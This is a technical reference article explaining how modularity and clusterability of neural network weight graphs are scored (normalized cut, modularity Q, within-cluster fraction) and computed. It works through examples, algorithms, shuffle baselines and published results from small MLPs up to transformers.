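# Modularity and clusterability scores for neural network weights, from small networks to large transformers

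## Neural networks as graphs of weights

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, and numbers, called weights, that set how strongly one neuron's output affects another's. Such a network can be drawn as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Modularity and clusterability scores measure how well the graph splits into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections to the rest. Researchers developed these scores mostly on small image classifiers. Large language models are far bigger and built differently, so it is not obvious that the same scores can be defined, computed or trusted for them.

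The simplest case is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and its own constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and a network's depth is its number of layers. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce a measure of error, the loss.

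*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used an MLP that sorts 28-by-28-pixel images into ten classes. It has 784 inputs, ten outputs and, between them, four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. That makes 1,818 nodes and 399,872 weights (calculated for this reference).

Some common additions to training change the weights and therefore the scores. Pruning deletes the weakest connections by setting their weights to zero; Filan and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights. L1 regularization adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which pushes many weights towards zero. L2 regularization adds the sum of their squares, which penalizes large weights most. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step (half in these MLPs) so that the network cannot depend on any single neuron.

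### From weights to a graph

A weight graph is a graph computed from the trained weights alone. To build one from an MLP, Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including input pixels and outputs, and draw an edge wherever a weight links two neurons. The edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, and its entry Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between nodes i and j, or zero if there is none. Weights run only between neighbouring layers, so even before pruning, fewer than a quarter of the 1.65 million pairs of nodes in the 1,818-node graph have an edge (calculated for this reference). Pruning sometimes removes all of a neuron's connections, and such neurons drop out of the graph.

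A node's degree is the total strength of its edges, dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. The volume of a set of nodes is the sum of their degrees. A partition divides all the nodes into non-overlapping sets, called clusters.

For example, a network might have inputs a and b, outputs c and d, and these weights: 0.9 from a to c, −0.1 from a to d, 0.2 from b to c, and −0.8 from b to d. The degrees of a, b, c and d are 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. If a and c form one cluster and b and d the other, the clusters have volumes of 2.1 and 1.9, and the edges between them have a total strength of 0.3. Pairing a with d and b with c instead raises that total to 1.7. Any sensible score rates the first division higher, but scores differ in what they compare the strength of the edges between clusters with.

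The graph omits the network's biases and the signs of its weights, so a weight of −0.8, by which one neuron suppresses another, counts as much as +0.8. It also omits direction. Signals in an MLP flow one way, from input to output, but most researchers in this area treat networks as undirected "for simplicity and tractability", as *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) puts it.

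In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's bias and all its incoming weights while halving all its outgoing weights changes the graph but not the network's outputs. When Filan and colleagues trained networks under a penalty meant to raise clusterability, they accounted for this by rescaling each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a fixed overall size and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate. They did not rescale the weights for their ordinary measurements, so two networks with identical behaviour can have different scores. This is a reason for caution in interpreting small differences.

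The weight graph can be built without running the network or choosing images to run it on. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used both the weight graph and a graph based on activity, in which the edge weight between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activity across a set of images. The activity graph is denser, because neurons in distant layers can correlate, and it depends on the images.

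Convolutional networks require another decision about what counts as a node. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across an image, applying the same grid at every position. It outputs a stack of new images, called channels, each of which maps where some pattern occurs. Filan and colleagues make each channel one node. A graph with a node for every pixel of every channel would repeat the same few weights many times. The weights that lead from one channel to another form a small grid, a two-dimensional slice of the layer's kernel, and the weight of the edge between the two channels is the L1 norm of that slice (the sum of its absolute values). The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gave much the same results.

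When batch normalization between two layers rescales each channel, the edge strengths are rescaled in the same way. The graph excludes the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end of the network. In networks with skip connections, where one layer's output feeds several later layers, Hod and colleagues count that output as a separate neuron for each layer it feeds.

The size of the graph depends heavily on these conventions. One of the small convolutional networks in Filan and colleagues' experiments has three convolutional layers, each with 64 channels and 3-by-3 kernels. Its graph has 192 nodes and 8,192 edges, which combine 73,728 weights (calculated for this reference).

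### Why researchers look for modules

Most of the interest in these graphs comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hope that it will help explain safety problems in current models and anticipate those in future ones. Nobody can take in hundreds of thousands of weights at once, let alone billions, but if a network consists of modules, an engineer can study each one separately and then combine the results. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that without modularity nobody could decompose a network into separate functional units at all.

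Layers and single neurons, the obvious candidates for modules, have mostly proved unsuitable. In the weight graph, a layer is close to the opposite of a module because its neurons have no direct connections to one another, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) notes. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated features, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among the reasons why networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components.

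Clusters of neurons are an intermediate unit, larger than a single neuron, and can span multiple layers. Hod and colleagues make the modest case that clustering can screen a network for groups of neurons that deserve a closer look, though it does not reveal what those groups do.

### Structure and function

All this assumes that a group of tightly connected neurons also performs its own function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) distinguish structural from functional modularity. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network divides into groups of neurons that are much more densely connected internally than to each other. Functional modularity is the degree to which parts of the network perform specialized and distinct functions, whether or not those parts match the structural groups. They describe a functional module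 as one that carries out part of a larger task, responds only to certain inputs, has limited access to information outside itself, and can be damaged without disrupting the other modules.

Neuroscientists test the last of these properties by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. The equivalent in an artificial network is ablation, which means switching off part of the network to see which abilities it loses. A score computed from a weight graph measures only structure and involves no ablation.

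A network can have a highly modular structure with little functional specialization, as Béna and Goodman (2021) showed in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They built a network from two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each and gave each half its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each half could therefore specialize in its own digit and tell the other half only whether that digit was odd or even, which takes a single bit. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves, from one in each direction up to all 10,000, and measured specialization in three ways. On two of the measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections were in place. The third, based on which weights matter for recognizing each digit, rose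 earlier but stayed low until the share fell to around 11%. The experiment used one toy task, so it doesn't establish where the threshold lies in other networks, but it is enough to refute the general inference from structure to function. The 2025 paper found the same pattern with smaller halves and a measure based on ablation.

A network can also have separate parts and still score poorly on a graph of neurons, because neurons may be the wrong nodes. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, on eleven cognitive tasks. In networks with a smooth activation function called tanh, they looked for sets of neurons whose removal would harm one of two unrelated tasks and spare the other. Their index of double dissociation was 0.00. It rose to 0.37 when they rotated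 the space of neural activity, so that a "part" could be a combination of many neurons, and to 0.47 with a more general linear transformation. The networks had separate machinery for the two tasks, but no division of the neurons would have exposed it. The comparison with clustering is slightly uneven, since Saha and colleagues trained their transformations to find two tasks named in advance, and a clustering algorithm doesn't have that information.

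### Transformers and the question of scale

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. Feed-forward neurons, which sit in MLP layers between the attention layers, work on one token's vector at a time. Both heads and neurons take their input from the stream through a linear map and add their output back to it. Elhage and colleagues stress that all layers pass information through this one channel. The network therefore has no direct weight between two neurons in different layers, and the edge between them has to be calculated from what one adds to the stream and what the other takes from it.

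Transformers also show a gap between structure and function. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) treated attention heads as nodes and built two graphs for each model. Edges in the first graph were computed from the weights and measured how strongly each head can feed each later head. Edges in the second measured how closely the heads' activity rose and fell together on ordinary text. The average correlation between the two sets of edges was 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and close to zero in two much smaller models, GPT-2 small (−0.03) and Pythia-160M (0.00). The correlation varied somewhat with depth and reached 0.40 in the first third of Pythia-160M. The correlations may be weak partly because the measure of activity records the size of a head's output but ignores its direction.

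At a larger scale, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scored every possible connection through the residual stream of seven language models, from heads, neurons and embeddings to everything downstream of them.

| Network | Neurons | Possible connections |
|---|---|---|
| MLP of Filan and colleagues | 1,818, with inputs and outputs | 399,872 |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 630 million |
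| Pythia-6.9B | 524,288 | 130 billion |

The connection counts for the two language models come from Wang, and the other figures were calculated for this reference. Neither model is large by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 4.7 million feed-forward neurons (calculated for this reference).

Scores are hard to compare across architectures even for networks well below that size. On the main score that Filan and colleagues use, lower means more clusterable. Their MLPs, trained on handwritten digits and then pruned, average 8.88 when training includes no other regularization. An untrained VGG, a deep convolutional network whose weights are still random, scores between 8.45 and 8.63. Taken at face value, these scores make the untrained VGG more clusterable than the trained and pruned MLPs. Comparing a score devised for about 1,800 neurons with one for a model that has hundreds of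 thousands or millions, and whose nodes and edges had to be defined afresh, raises the question of what conditions would make the comparison meaningful.

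## Three scores and how they are computed

The three common scores are the normalized cut (n-cut), modularity Q and the within-cluster fraction C. A network with two inputs (x₁ and x₂), two hidden neurons (h₁ and h₂) and two outputs (y₁ and y₂) can illustrate how they differ. The weights within each column, from x₁ to h₁ to y₁ and from x₂ to h₂ to y₂, are all 0.9. The four weights between the columns are all 0.1. Each input and output therefore has degree 1, each hidden neuron has degree 2, and the graph has volume 8. All figures for this network were calculated for this reference.

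### The normalized cut

The most obvious score is the cut, the total strength of the edges between clusters. Minimizing it often gives a useless answer, as von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains, because the cheapest cut may just separate a single node from all the others. Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, were looking for a way to divide pictures into regions, and proposed a measure that avoids this problem. It divides the strength of the edges leaving each cluster by the cluster's volume. For clusters X₁ to Xₖ, the normalized cut is

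n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges between Xᵢ and the rest of the graph. A single node now makes an expensive cluster. All its edges lead out, so its fraction is 1, the highest possible.

In the six-neuron network, the natural clusters are the two columns. Each has a volume of 4, and four edges of strength 0.1 leave it, so its fraction is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The n-cut is the sum of the two fractions, 0.2.

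The n-cut can also be interpreted as a probability, an idea Filan and colleagues adapt from *A Random Walks View of Spectral Segmentation* (2001). Each edge has two ends, one at each node it connects. Suppose we pick one of the k clusters uniformly at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its nodes, with probability proportional to the edge's strength. The probability that this edge leads out of the cluster is n-cut/k. This is 0.1 in the example. For the pruned digit classifiers, which have an average n-cut of 8.88 at k = 12, it is 0.74, so about three quarters of a typical cluster's connection strength leads to other clusters.

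The same reading gives the score of a network without structure. If edges are independent of the clusters, an edge that starts in cluster Xᵢ also ends there with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the total volume, and leaves with a probability of one minus that share. The shares add up to 1, so the k fractions add up to k − 1 for any cluster sizes. With the 12 clusters that Filan and colleagues normally use, this baseline is 11. Their untrained networks score slightly lower, at 10.2 to 10.4 for the MLPs and 10.90 to 10.95 for the small convolutional networks. This is partly because a search for good clusters finds some chance groupings even in random weights.

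An n-cut therefore means little without its k. Filan and colleagues also clustered pruned MLPs of the same kind with smaller numbers of clusters:

| k | n-cut | Value without structure | n-cut/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 4.56 | 6 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 7.14 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 8.88 | 11 | 0.74 |

We calculated the last two columns for this reference. Dividing by k removes much of the difference but not all, because splitting a network into more parts cuts more edges.

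### Spectral clustering

A low n-cut is only informative if somebody has looked for the best clusters, and an exhaustive search is out of the question. There are about 10¹⁹⁵³ ways to divide 1,818 neurons into 12 clusters (calculated for this reference). Minimizing n-cut is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that finds the exact answer quickly for every large graph. Filan and colleagues use an approximate method from Shi and Malik, normalized spectral clustering:

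1. Write down the adjacency matrix A and the degree matrix D, which has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
2. Compute the Laplacian L = D − A and its normalized form D⁻¹L.
3. Find the first k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per node, that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. The first k are those with the smallest eigenvalues.
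4. Give each node k coordinates, namely its entries in the k eigenvectors.
5. Group the nodes by their coordinates with the k-means algorithm. It starts from k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.

The n-cut of the resulting clusters is the network's score.

To see why eigenvectors help, take any list f of numbers, one per node. The Laplacian turns it into a measure of disagreement between neighbours:

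fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)².

The sum is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. Let f equal 1/√vol(X) for the nodes in a cluster X and 0 for all others. Only edges that leave the cluster contribute, and the sum is exactly W(X, rest)/vol(X), the cluster's term in the n-cut. Minimizing n-cut therefore means choosing k lists of this form whose sums have the lowest total. Only the restriction to this form makes the problem difficult. A relaxation of the problem allows any numbers in the lists, subject to a condition that keeps the lists distinct and of fixed size, and the first k eigenvectors solve it exactly. The k-means step then converts the eigenvectors' continuous values into clusters.

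In the six-neuron network, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node, and its eigenvalue is 0. The second has eigenvalue 0.2 and equals +1 throughout one column and −1 throughout the other, so k-means easily separates the columns. The minimum of the relaxation, which is the sum of the first k eigenvalues, cannot exceed the lowest n-cut of any division into k clusters. Here the sum is 0 + 0.2, which equals the n-cut of the columns, so no other pair of clusters has a lower n-cut.

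Such a proof is rarely possible for larger networks, but the best possible n-cut still lies between the sum of the eigenvalues and the n-cut of the clusters found. The k-means step adds some variation because it starts from random centres. Filan and colleagues ran it from 10 starts for most networks, and from 100 for their largest image classifiers, whose clusters were less stable.

### What the Cheeger inequalities guarantee

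The Cheeger inequalities connect the eigenvalues to the quality of the best clusters. They use a cluster's expansion, which is just its term in the n-cut, W(X, rest)/vol(X). Let ρ(k) be the lowest value that the largest expansion can take among k non-overlapping sets of nodes, and let λₖ be the kth smallest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian. For two sets, the classical inequality is

λ₂/2 ≤ ρ(2) ≤ √(2λ₂).

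A graph therefore splits well into two if and only if its second eigenvalue is close to zero. For the six-neuron network, the inequality places ρ(2) between 0.10 and 0.63, and the true value is 0.10.

Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, proved a version for any number of sets:

λₖ/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ O(k²)√λₖ,

where O(k²) stands for some constant times k². The left-hand side is useful in practice. If the 12th eigenvalue is large, no search, however clever, will find 12 well-separated clusters. The right-hand side promises that good clusters exist when λₖ is small, but the promise is weak. An expansion can't exceed 1 anyway, and if the constant is 1, the bound for k = 12 only drops below 1 when λ₁₂ is under about 0.00005 (calculated for this reference). *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number*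 (2024) points out that the upper bound can become trivial for large k. Lee and colleagues obtain a better one, O(√(λ₂ₖ log k)), by looking at the eigenvalue numbered 2k, which would be the 24th for 12 clusters.

These results do not guarantee the performance of the algorithm that researchers run on neural networks. The proof by Lee and colleagues uses a random geometric partition instead of k-means, and they leave open whether k-means can be analysed in the same way. Von Luxburg's tutorial states that the relaxed solution comes with no guarantee compared with the exact one. It gives the example of a ladder-shaped graph with 4r nodes and some rungs missing, where the best division into halves cuts two edges but an unnormalized form of spectral clustering cuts r.

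*Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) says that some of the tutorial's claims about approximation guarantees are incorrect. For two clusters, at least, the proof of Cheeger's inequality does give a guarantee, because it constructs a cut with expansion of at most √(2λ₂). But when the best cut has very low expansion, this bound can still be many times higher than the optimum. So although a low n-cut shows that good clusters exist, a high one may only mean that spectral clustering failed to find them, unless the eigenvalues are high too.

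### Modularity Q and the Louvain algorithm

Modularity Q comes from the study of social and information networks, where researchers look for communities of closely linked people or pages. It compares the edge weight inside clusters with the amount expected by chance. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, give the version for weighted graphs. With m as the total strength of all edges and dᵢ as the degree of node i,

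Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes in the same cluster. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the null model. If somebody cut every edge in two and joined the loose ends at random, nodes i and j would share that much edge strength on average. Adding up the pairs cluster by cluster gives a form that is easier to work with: Q is the share of edge weight inside clusters, minus the sum of the squares of the clusters' shares of the total volume. In the six-neuron network, 3.6 of the 4.0 units of edge weight lie inside the columns, and each column has half the volume. Q is therefore 0.9 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4.

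Maximizing Q exactly is also computationally hard. Blondel and colleagues proposed an approximate method, now known as the Louvain algorithm. Every node begins as its own cluster. The algorithm visits the nodes in turn, calculates how much Q would change if the node moved into each neighbour's cluster, and makes the best move if it raises Q. A node may move several times. When no single move raises Q, each cluster becomes one node of a smaller graph, and the weights of the edges between two clusters are summed into one edge. The algorithm repeats these steps on the smaller graph and stops when a round brings no improvement. All of Blondel and colleagues' examples needed fewer than five rounds.

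Each step is cheap because the change in Q depends on a few totals. When a node of degree d joins a cluster of volume V to which it has edges of total strength s, the definition of Q gives

ΔQ = s/m − dV/2m².

Blondel and colleagues print the first term as s/2m, which matches the definition only if s counts every edge twice. In the example, moving x₁ into h₁'s group raises Q by 0.1625, while moving it into h₂'s lowers Q by 0.0375, so x₁ joins h₁. Adding the output y₁ to their group then raises Q by 0.131. Louvain stops at the two columns, since merging them would reduce Q from 0.4 to 0.

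The algorithm found the number of clusters, two in this case, without needing it as an input, which is one of its advantages over spectral clustering. It is also fast, and *Faster unfolding of communities* (2015) estimates that its running time is proportional to the number of edges. Its results depend on the order in which it visits the nodes, though Blondel and colleagues found little effect on Q in preliminary tests. In a retrospective fifteen years later, *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2023), the method's creators observe that people often treat finding communities and maximizing Q as the same thing, despite Q's limitations. One limitation is that maximizing Q tends to merge small clusters in large graphs, which is known as the resolution limit.

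### Converting between n-cut and Q

Q and n-cut count the same edges, so when the clusters have equal volumes one score determines the other. Each of k such clusters has a volume of 2m/k. The share of edge weight between clusters is then Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest)/2m, which equals n-cut/k, and the squared volume shares add up to k × (1/k)² = 1/k. Hence

Q = 1 − n-cut/k − 1/k = (k − 1 − n-cut)/k.

This matches the example, where (2 − 1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. An n-cut of k − 1, the value without structure, gives a Q of 0. The pruned MLPs with an n-cut of 8.88 would have a Q of about 0.18 if their 12 clusters had equal volumes (calculated for this reference).

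When cluster volumes are very unequal, the scores can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 11 tiny groups of neurons each have 0.1% of the volume and no connections to anything else, and the remaining 98.9% forms a twelfth cluster. The n-cut is a perfect 0, but Q is about 0.02 because almost all the edge weight would fall inside the large cluster by chance (calculated for this reference).

Filan and colleagues ran into this problem when some of their networks trained with L2 regularization had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected. They judged that these scores misrepresented most of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. This was reasonable, but it makes their L2 results a selected sample. Reporting Q alongside n-cut would have exposed the problem without discarding any networks.

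### The within-cluster fraction C

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler score that applies to one weight matrix at a time. The rows of the matrix W are the neurons of one layer and its columns are the neurons of the next. Divide both into k clusters, and pair each row cluster with a column cluster. Then

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over weights inside paired clusters) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all weights).

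The pairing divides the matrix into k × k blocks, of which k lie inside clusters, so an arbitrary division into equal clusters scores about k/k² = 1/k. Each weight matrix of the six-neuron network has two weights of 0.9 within columns and two of 0.1 between columns, so C = 1.62/1.64, or about 0.988.

Because C squares the weights, it overstates how much of the connection strength lies inside clusters. The columns contain 90% of the absolute weight but 98.8% of the squared weight. Even weights of 0.6 inside two clusters and 0.4 between them give a C of 0.69 (calculated for this reference). Golechha and colleagues square the weights to penalize large connections between clusters more heavily than small ones. C also changes smoothly with the weights, so they can build a training loss on it. Blondel and colleagues' formula for Q handles any non-negative weights, and taking absolute values removes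 the negative signs. Golechha and colleagues' objection that Q is unsuitable because its calculation assumes weights of 0 or 1 is therefore too strong.

To find clusters in a single matrix, Golechha and colleagues adapt spectral clustering to bipartite graphs, those whose nodes form two sets with edges only between the sets. Let A be the matrix of connection strengths, and let D_U and D_V be diagonal matrices of its row and column sums. The method computes

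Ã = D_U^(−1/2) A D_V^(−1/2)

and takes its singular value decomposition, which plays the part that eigenvectors play for a square symmetric matrix. It yields one set of vectors for the rows and another for the columns. Each singular value equals one minus an eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian of the same two-layer graph. In the example, the singular values are 1 and 0.8, corresponding to eigenvalues of 0 and 0.2.

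The algorithm then runs k-means on the rows and the columns separately. Each run numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so row cluster 1 need not belong with column cluster 1. C depends on how the clusters are paired, which the published steps do not address. In the six-neuron network, pairing them the wrong way round would change C from 0.988 to 0.012. Computing C after separate runs therefore requires an extra step that matches each row cluster to the column cluster with which it shares the most weight.

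### Differences in convention

Papers define n-cut differently. Von Luxburg's tutorial multiplies the n-cut sum by one half, as do Hod and colleagues, while Filan and colleagues do not. With this factor, the example scores 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the value without structure at k = 12 is 5.5 instead of 11. The tutorial is inconsistent, because its later formula for two clusters, which adds the probabilities that a random walker leaves each one, is correct only without the factor. The factor does not change which clusters are best, so it matters only when comparing scores across papers. Every n-cut given here omits it.

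The formula for Q in Golechha and colleagues' appendix has denominators twice the usual size and would give 0.325 for the six-neuron network. Their own measurements use C instead of Q.

For k clusters of equal volume, the scores have these reference points (calculated for this reference):

| Score | Strength of a connection | Without structure | Complete separation | Six-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
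| n-cut | absolute weight | k − 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Q | absolute weight | 0 | 1 − 1/k | 0.4 |
| C | squared weight | 1/k | 1 | 0.988 |

The scores also differ in scope. Researchers usually compute n-cut and Q on the whole graph, so layers with large weights influence them more than layers with small ones. They compute C separately for each matrix, and multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't change C. But high values of C in two successive layers don't imply that a module spans both. Golechha and colleagues note that a module spans both only if the column clusters of the first matrix are the row clusters of the second.

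### Why Louvain divides MLPs badly

Louvain is attractive for neural networks because it is fast and chooses k automatically. However, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) tested it on small MLPs trained by reinforcement learning and found that it often split modules that were clearly visible in a drawing of the network.

The null model in the modularity score Q allows an edge between any two nodes. In an MLP, only neurons in adjacent layers can share an edge, so Q falls whenever a cluster contains two neurons from the same layer or from non-adjacent layers. Modules that span many layers contain many such pairs.

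For example, suppose an MLP consists of two completely separate columns, with five layers of weights of equal total strength. The correct clusters are the two columns, which give a Q of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Cutting both columns in half at the middle layer of weights puts a fifth of the edge weight between clusters but creates four equal clusters, so Q rises to 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 (calculated for this reference). This error comes from Q itself, so a better search would not fix it.

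The other reason is that an input feature often feeds many neurons in the first hidden layer (high fan-out). The input and the neurons it feeds form a densely connected group that raises Q, even though the group covers only one layer of weights and performs no recognizable part of the computation. This may have mattered more in Soligo and colleagues' own networks, because they have only three layers of weights, too few for the arithmetic above to favour cutting two equal columns in half.

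Soligo and colleagues propose isolation as an alternative to Q. A module's isolation is the absolute weight inside it divided by the sum of that weight and the weight crossing its boundary. A partition's isolation is the average over its modules, except that a partition with only one module scores 0 by definition. Each column of the six-neuron network has 1.8 units of weight inside and 0.4 crossing, so its isolation is 1.8/2.2, or 0.82.

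A cluster's isolation is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the cluster's term in the n-cut (calculated for this reference). Isolation therefore avoids the faulty null model but, like n-cut, depends on the number of clusters, k. In a network without structure, isolation is about 1/3 for two equal clusters and 1/23 for twelve, so maximizing isolation alone would favour a few large modules.

The corrected procedure balances isolation against a measure of function. It has three stages:

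1. Run Louvain on the weight graph without the input neurons, then assign each input to the cluster to which it connects most strongly.
2. Do the same for a second graph, in which the edges are correlations between the neurons' activity while the network runs.
3. Merge neighbouring clusters of the first partition, one pair at a time, choosing whichever merger most increases the sum of its isolation and its agreement with the second partition. Stop when no merger helps.

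The adjusted Rand index measures agreement, and is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last stage only merges modules, so it can rejoin modules that Louvain has split but cannot separate neurons that Louvain has wrongly put together.

Compared with standard Louvain, the merging stage raised isolation by 16.8% on average and agreement by 33.7%. Leaving out the inputs at the start raised isolation by another 2.4% and lowered agreement by 1.6%. These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the procedure selects mergers to increase those two scores. They show that Louvain misses better-scoring partitions, but an independent test, such as ablation, is needed to determine whether the new modules do separate jobs.

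The correction also loses one advantage of weight graphs, because it requires running the network. Soligo and colleagues recorded activity over 10,000 episodes of each task. They consider the agreement score less reliable in densely connected networks, where the activity graph itself divides less cleanly. Most networks trained without pressure towards sparsity are densely connected.

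## Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself

With 12 clusters, the pruned digit classifiers have an average n-cut of 8.88, well below the 11 expected if edges were unrelated to the clusters. That alone is poor evidence of modules, because a clustering algorithm can find somewhat good clusters in almost any graph.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that a graph can have high modularity by chance, even when every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. If there are 200 nodes and the chance of a link is 2%, the graph has about 400 links, and an arbitrary division into seven equal groups leaves about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 links inside each group. Those groups then contain 63% of all the links, which gives a Q of about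 0.49 (calculated for this reference). Modularity due to chance is higher when each node has few links, so pruning increases it. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral conclude that researchers must always compare a network's modularity with that of a random graph, and *When are networks truly modular?* reaches the same conclusion.

Any unevenness in the weights can also make a network clusterable, as Filan (2024) points out in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the 2021 work. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, putting the neurons they connect into the same cluster lowers the n-cut, wherever those weights are.

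### The shuffle test

Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. Absolute clusterability is how low a network's n-cut is. Relative clusterability is how low it is compared with the n-cuts of shuffled copies, which have the same weights in each layer but in random positions. The test works as follows:

1. Cluster the trained network with k = 12 and record its n-cut.
2. Make a copy in which the entries of each weight matrix are in random order. Weights never move from one layer to another.
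3. Cluster the copy from scratch and record its n-cut.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get 50 copies, or 100 for the large ImageNet models.
5. Compare the trained network's n-cut with those of the copies.

The third step clusters the copy again because the original network's clusters would be arbitrary in it. With its own clusters, the copy has the same opportunity as the original to score well by chance.

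One result of the comparison is a one-sided p-value, the probability that a network with randomly placed weights would score at least as low as the trained one. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* gives the usual formula, r/(1 + R), where R is the number of random copies and r is the trained network's rank among them. A network that scores lower than all its copies has rank 1, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/51 (about 0.02) with 50 copies and 1/101 (about 0.01) with 100. A p-value of 1 means that the trained network is less clusterable than every copy.

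The Z-score is the trained network's n-cut minus the copies' average, divided by the copies' standard deviation. When the network's n-cut is lower than every copy's, the Z-score can still distinguish a small gap from a large one, but the p-value can't. A Z-score far from zero doesn't necessarily mean the difference is large in practice, because the copies' n-cuts can be so similar that even a small difference produces one.

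*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the 2020 predecessor of the work by Filan and colleagues, includes a network that pruning made more clusterable in absolute terms but less clusterable than its shuffles. The network was an MLP trained with dropout on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, converted to 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. With four clusters, its n-cut before pruning was 2.149, against 2.233 for its shuffles, a difference of only 4% but roughly 40 standard deviations (calculated for this reference). Pruning lowered its n-cut to 2.040, but every shuffle of the pruned network had a lower n-cut still, with an average of 1.990.

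### Results for small MLPs

Filan and colleagues trained their digit classifiers on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The n-cuts below are all for 12 clusters:

| MNIST networks | Trained n-cut | Average of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2 to 10.4 | – |
| Pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 |

Pruned networks have a lower n-cut than untrained ones, but so do their shuffled copies. If an untrained network scores 10.3, training and pruning lower the n-cut by 1.42, and the shuffled copies show a drop of 1.12, nearly four fifths as much. With dropout, the shuffled copies reproduce about half of the drop (calculated for this reference). Without dropout, most of the improvement therefore comes from the distribution of the weights, especially the many zeros, and the rest from where training placed them.

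The difference between the networks and their shuffles is small in practical terms. The chance that a connection leads out of its cluster (n-cut/k) is 0.74 for the pruned networks and 0.765 for their shuffles. With dropout, the figures are 0.70 and 0.77 (calculated for this reference). Golechha and colleagues later described the clusters that spectral clustering finds in pretrained models as highly enmeshed. This is compatible with relative clusterability, since a network can be more clusterable than all its shuffles even if most of its connections run between clusters.

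The 2020 paper gives results for more kinds of images. The researchers trained and pruned ten networks of the same size in each condition and compared each with 320 shuffled copies at k = 4. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The last column counts the networks that scored better than every shuffled copy in a stricter test, which shuffles only the nonzero weights.

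| Images | Dropout | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Beat all shuffles | Beat all nonzero shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
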